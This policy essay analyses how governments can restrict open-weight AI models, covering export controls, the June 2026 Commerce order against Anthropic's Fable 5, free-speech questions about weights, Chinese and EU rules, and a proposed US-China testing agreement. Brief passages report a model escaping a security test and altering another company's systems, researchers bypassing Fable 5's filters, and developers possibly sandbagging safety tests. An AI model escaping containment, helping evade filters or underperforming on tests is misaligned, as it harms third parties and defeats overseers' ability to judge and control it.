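A government may have good reason to restrict a model but be unable to do so, because a developer can publish weights from almost any country and no court order can recover all the copies. Governments can still use the law at several points, from the purchase of chips to the misuse of a finished model.

### Where law can act

| Point | What a government can do | What limits it |
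|---|---|---|
| Before training | Require a licence or a report for very large training runs, or keep training methods secret | Better methods let developers train capable models with fewer chips |
| Before release | Require tests or a licence, or forbid publication | Developers in other countries may ignore the rule |
| At hosting sites | Order sites such as Hugging Face to remove a model | People can share copies through foreign sites and file-sharing networks |
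| At chips and cloud services | Restrict the sale and rental of chips | Small models run on ordinary computers |
| At use | Punish misuse, and regulate products that contain a model | Police usually act after the harm, if they find the offender |

Only the first two can keep weights private. The others make a public model harder to find or run.

MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, thinks the later points of control are still worth using. People who want a banned model usually have to download it from a site like Hugging Face or run it on computers rented from companies like Amazon and Google, and an American ban could apply to all of these companies. MacCarthy compares such a ban to gun control, which improves public safety even though some criminals still get guns.

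Banning a model would probably keep ordinary companies from using it, but would do less to stop criminals. In 2023 Mistral published models through BitTorrent, a file-sharing network with no central site to shut down. Alibaba runs a large model library in China, outside the reach of American courts. Cloud companies could search for exact copies of a banned model's file, but even slight fine-tuning changes the file. These companies have the most influence over the largest models, which few people can run without renting chips.

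*Responsibility follows control* argues for rules aimed at whoever controls each decision, such as the company that puts a model into a product. It supports blocking a release only if such rules could not prevent a serious danger in time. This order makes sense for most harms. For example, a regulator can fine the owner of a biased hiring tool. But someone used GLM-5.3 to build a working attack on Firefox in 12 hours, which is faster than any regulator works.

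### American policy from 2024 to early 2026

In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US government agency, advised against restricting the publication of weights "at this time" and recommended watching for unacceptable risks, according to Akin Gump's *NTIA Releases Report on Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024).

NTIA had compared three policies: restricting weights, monitoring them, and accepting or promoting openness. Its *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models* lists the drawbacks of restriction. Restricting weights could slow safety research and drive investment abroad, and the risks would persist if other countries kept publishing. A badly chosen threshold could also miss harmful models. People were making sexual images of children with models far below 10 billion weights,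 the minimum in NTIA's definition of a dual-use model. Monitoring avoids these drawbacks, but it requires expert staff and a government willing to act when the evidence changes.

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the first American export rule on weights. It required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced closed models. King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips* explains that the rule did not cover closed models trained with fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, or any open-weight models. *The Open Weight Paradox* quotes BIS's reasoning that the benefits of letting developers publish weights without a licence "currently outweigh the risks".

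A company would therefore have needed permission to send its private weights to some foreign data centres, but not to publish them. This distinction makes some sense, because the rule was meant to keep rival states from getting weights that American companies wanted to protect, and few companies would give away their most valuable product to avoid applying for a licence.

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. Two days before the deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule and told officials not to enforce it. BIS formally repealed the rule only in November 2026, in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

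The new administration favoured open models. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 left the decision to publish with developers and told agencies to create a supportive environment for open models. A few weeks later Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, contrasted this with the previous year, when officials in Washington were debating a ban, according to Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official* (2025).

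### Early government access to new models

On 2 June 2026, two months after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. According to HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026), the order set up a voluntary framework for developers to give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before release, mainly so officials can check its hacking ability. The order states that it creates no licensing requirement. Later that month, the administration reportedly asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 initially to a small group of approved organisations.

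The administration had still not published the framework by mid-October, and Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders could not tell which models it covers. MacCarthy reports that it apparently excludes open-weight models, partly because Nvidia and a group of smaller technology companies campaigned against proposals to restrict Chinese open models in retaliation for distillation.

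If so, the government reviews models that a developer can correct after release but not models that nobody can recall. MacCarthy points to Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model that got onto the internet during a security test and altered another company's systems. Meta was then planning to publish the weights of the next version, and MacCarthy sees no reason why that plan should exempt that version from review.

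Reviewers can test a copy of an open model without its safeguards, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. This is a better answer to the usual defence of the exclusion, that testing an open model's safeguards is pointless because users can remove them, than MacCarthy's reply that people can get around the safeguards of closed models too.

### The order of 12 June

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 has strong filters and was open to the public, while only selected partners could use Mythos 5. Three days later, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the US, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced that the company was switching off both models for everyone. The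 company had no reliable way to check users' nationality, and HSF Kramer reports that it had 90 minutes to comply.

Researchers at Amazon had found a way past Fable 5's filters. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said the method made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model (Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Anthropic said the method had revealed only a few minor flaws. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that in one case Fable 5 also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw, but that the same code could be written by every other model Anthropic tested, including Kimi K2.7, from Moonshot's family of open-weight models.

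Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the method more than 99% of the time, though it also blocks harmless programming requests more often. The company also promised the government earlier access to new models. Commerce withdrew the controls on 30 June, and both models returned the next day.

*Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (Michael Aaron Cody, 2026) takes the reversal as a sign that such a restriction is hard to sustain when people can get similar abilities elsewhere. That may be part of the explanation, but the government also got a new filter and earlier access, so it may have reversed course because it had what it wanted.

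The order does show how much control a government has over hosted models. Commerce cut off hundreds of millions of people from a product within hours, which it could not have done if they had already downloaded the model.

### Whether using a model is an export

American export rules cover information as well as goods. Releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the US can count as exporting it to that person's country, which lawyers call a "deemed export". The rules also let the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) impose a licence requirement on a company by letter, with immediate effect and no public consultation. BIS had used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China, but never to restrict an AI model.

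Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that the export rules cover access to the model. A person who sends Fable 5 a question gets an answer and never sees the weights, the code or the design. BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to technology does not by itself count as a release of it, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules. The letter also relied on a provision about military intelligence in particular countries, such as Russia and China, but the letter applied to foreigners from every country.

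Commerce's best argument is probably that foreign companies can distill a hosted model. The essay compares this to ordinary software. A skilled person can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the machine code that a computer runs, but the rules do not treat giving machine code to a foreigner in the US as a deemed export. So it would be strange to treat a chat with a model more strictly.

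Rozenshtein finds the legal framework plausible on its face but raises a similar doubt. Export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners' use of American software over the internet, and in January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend them to remote access. The government might argue instead that some of a model's answers, such as instructions for building a cyber weapon, are controlled technology, but the letter named the models rather than particular answers.

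Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued over the order on 23 June, a week before Commerce withdrew it. The government's case looks weak for ordinary use of a hosted model, based on the arguments so far.

Weights fit the export rules much better, because whoever receives them has the technology itself. But Rozenshtein notes that a control on weights would lock many foreign employees out of their own company's models. According to Graylin and Rosenwasser's *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (2026), up to 70% of technical staff at leading laboratories are foreign-born.

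### Where export controls can still work

The export rules also exempt published technology and software. Commerce would probably have to narrow this exemption to stop a developer from publishing weights. It narrowed the exemption in 2020 to keep control over computer files that a 3D printer or milling machine can use directly to make a gun, even if somebody posts them online. Weights resemble those files in that a machine can run them without anybody understanding them.

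With a narrower exemption, export controls would in practice ban developers from publishing weights. An article in Just Security points out that developers would have to check who each recipient was, which would end open access, and that the controls would do little about misuse inside the US.

In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open models, but "only at the right chokepoints". Chips are the obvious candidate.

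Chinese companies cannot freely buy the most advanced American chips, but they can rent them in other countries. A rule that BIS issued in November 2026 requires a licence to supply chips to a foreign data centre that will provide large amounts of computing to companies based in China or certain other countries. Data centres that already provide such computing have 90 days to get a licence. Exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on.

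Chip controls could slow the training of the next strong Chinese model, leaving less to publish, but they don't affect models that are already public. They may even encourage publication, because Chinese developers without enough chips to serve all their users have more reason to let others run their models. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) lists this shortage among the reasons for open releases. Chip controls therefore probably make Chinese open models less capable but don't reduce how many are released.

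### Whether weights are speech

The US constitution makes it very hard for the government to stop a publication in advance. Courts made a temporary exception in the *Progressive* case, for an article on the hydrogen bomb. In *Bernstein*, judges held that the constitution protects the source code of an encryption program as speech. If weights are also speech, a law that requires a licence to publish them may be unconstitutional.

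Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, thinks weights are mostly not speech protected by the First Amendment. Programmers write source code partly for other people to read, whereas weights mainly make a computer do something. He borrows an example from the law professor Orin Kerr, who observed that handing someone a new padlock may be the best way to explain it, though this does not make the padlock speech.

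Several groups disagreed in their comments to the NTIA. The Abundance Institute argued that weights communicate information to a computer and that people who publish them have a "protected speech interest". But nearly every digital file communicates information to a computer, so this argument would protect far too much. A better argument is that weights are scientific data. Researchers study them to learn how models work, although most people who download a model just want to run it.

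Rozenshtein allows for exceptions. A government could not ban a video game merely because its machine code is unreadable, since players have a right to the game. A ban on weights that kept people from using AI at all might fail for the same reason. Publishing weights as a protest against regulation might also be an exception. A ban on every large open model would therefore be easier to challenge than a ban on a few models with a specific dangerous ability, especially if people could still use hosted versions of those models.

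Even if weights are speech, the government might still be able to restrict their publication. *The Open Weight Paradox* predicts that courts would apply strict scrutiny, their most demanding test. In 2001, however, a federal appeals court agreed that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but upheld an order against distributing it, because the law targeted what the program did rather than any idea it expressed. A court could apply the same reasoning to a model that writes exploits.

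That reasoning also explains why licensing a release differs from censoring a paper. A developer barred from publishing its weights can still publish a paper describing how it trained the model and what the model can do, and others can discuss and criticise it. Censoring the paper would stop the ideas from spreading. The classification policy that Mark and Scher examined would be much harder to defend in court because it also makes training methods secret, which removes this difference.

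Since the question is open, Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, recommends building constitutional protections into any licensing system from the start. In a 1965 case about film censorship, the Supreme Court set out the protections required: the censor must decide quickly, go to court to keep a ban in place, and prove its case there, and the court must rule promptly. A licensing law for weights could copy these rules. The letter of 12 June would be a poor model for such a law because it gave no details of the danger and no deadline for lifting the ban.

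### China's position

In July 2026 President Xi Jinping told an AI conference in Shanghai that countries should "encourage open source and openness". His next point, Webster notes, was about keeping AI secure and controllable. Webster concludes that the government has not yet decided how to balance the two, although many listeners heard the first remark as full support for open weights.

Webster has no doubt that Beijing could stop Chinese companies from publishing weights, so the continuing releases suggest that officials find the risks acceptable. Open models bring China attention and goodwill abroad, and they undercut expensive American services. Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would change the policy, because the state already watches the platforms where dissidents would have to organise. He thinks a threat of cyberattacks on China is more likely to change it.

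Graylin and Rosenwasser report that China requires every AI service for the public to pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator before release, and that more than 700 models had done so by the end of 2025. But the rule applies to services for people in China, so it doesn't obviously cover a company that posts weights for foreigners to download.

China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies on 16 October 2026, a step closer to controlling weights. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, the draft covers deploying restricted models abroad but not foreigners' use of them through websites, apps or APIs. This is nearly the reverse of the American order in June, which targeted use.

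The draft exempts technology already public through papers or open-source releases, and offers simpler licensing for open-source exports. A developer that wanted to publish a new restricted model would therefore apparently need an easily obtained licence. If the final rules keep this arrangement, officials could approve ordinary releases and refuse a dangerous one without announcing a change of policy. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro the following month, so the draft has not stopped even the strongest Chinese releases.

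### The European Union's rules

The EU's AI Act does not forbid publishing weights. It exempts most open models from some of the paperwork required for closed ones. A general-purpose model with "systemic risk" is not exempt. The Act presumes this risk if training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American rule of 2025.

The developer of such a model must test it, including by simulating attacks, and must reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can order it to restrict or withdraw a model.

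These duties apply to both open and closed models, but some are much harder to meet for open ones. A developer can't keep reducing the risks of copies it does not control. If a model would be safe enough only when hosted privately, the duty to reduce risk could in effect forbid publishing it. However, the developer makes that judgement first, and the Commission may disagree only after publication. Withdrawing the model would then stop new downloads from the developer but not recover existing copies. The Act covers foreign companies that offer models in the EU, and the threat of a fine will matter more to Meta than to a start-up with no European business.

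### If other countries keep publishing

The most common objection to a national restriction is the NTIA's warning that the risks would persist if other countries kept publishing weights. The strength of this objection depends on which country imposes the restriction and which model it restricts.

If the US alone had forbidden open releases, the best public model in December 2026 would still have been Kimi K3.1 Pro. If China alone had forbidden them, it would have been Amazon's Ergo, which was about three months behind on Raschka's measure. If both had, the best public model would have come from a third country such as France and would probably have been weaker still. This comparison ignores how companies would respond. For example, American developers might publish stronger models to win over the customers of their former Chinese rivals.

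The objection is therefore strong when others have already published models as capable as the one a country restricts, but it fails for a model that is clearly ahead. If Anthropic had published Claude Mythos Preview in April, criminals would have had it almost five months before GLM-5.3. An American law forbidding that release would have delayed their access by those months without any help from China.

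Restricting models has drawbacks even when it works. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that attempts to deny AI to others discourage foreign governments and businesses from depending on American models and push them towards Chinese ones. But their example is the June order, which took away a service people were already using. A developer that never publishes its newest weights, but lets foreigners use the model through an API, gives them much less reason to switch.

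Supporters of restriction reply that only a few countries train the strongest models. This is true for now, so the US and China could together prevent nearly all of the most capable open releases. As training methods improve, however, companies in more countries will be able to build a model as dangerous as GLM-5.3. An agreement between the two governments would then delay the spread of each new ability by perhaps a year or two rather than prevent it. That might be enough time to repair many software flaws.

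### An agreement that both sides could check

MacCarthy thinks the US and China can cooperate on narrow technical dangers, as their police already do against online scams and child abuse networks. He would make safety testing a condition for selling any model in the US, open or closed, which would give Chinese developers a reason to comply. He saw the AI safety talks that the two governments had planned for September as a good place to start.

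A workable agreement could be short. Both governments would adopt the same tests for a few dangerous abilities, such as writing exploits for current browsers. Developers in each country would run the tests on a copy of their model with its safeguards removed. If the model scored above an agreed level, the developer would have to wait a fixed period before publishing the weights, and defenders in both countries would have access to the model during that time.

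Such an agreement would be easier to verify than most arms control agreements, because centrifuges can be hidden from inspectors but a published model is visible to everyone. The United States and China would each declare their test results before releasing a model. After the release, the other country's testers could download the model and run the agreed tests within days to check those results. Neither side would have to show the other an unreleased model.

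Leaks would be harder to judge. If weights appeared anonymously on a file-sharing network, the government responsible could blame thieves, and the other side might be unable to disprove it. Either side could also cheat by making a model look weak on the tests, though outside researchers would probably notice once they began fine-tuning it. A violation could not be undone, so the agreement would have to rely on penalties, such as losing access to the other country's market.

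The clearest evidence that restraint can spread would be a Chinese developer withholding a finished model for months because it failed such a test, while competitors gained customers. Z.AI's two-week delay with GLM-5.3 is a small step in that direction. If Chinese developers instead kept publishing models above the agreed level, the US could still protect any lead its closed models had, but only for the few months it lasted.
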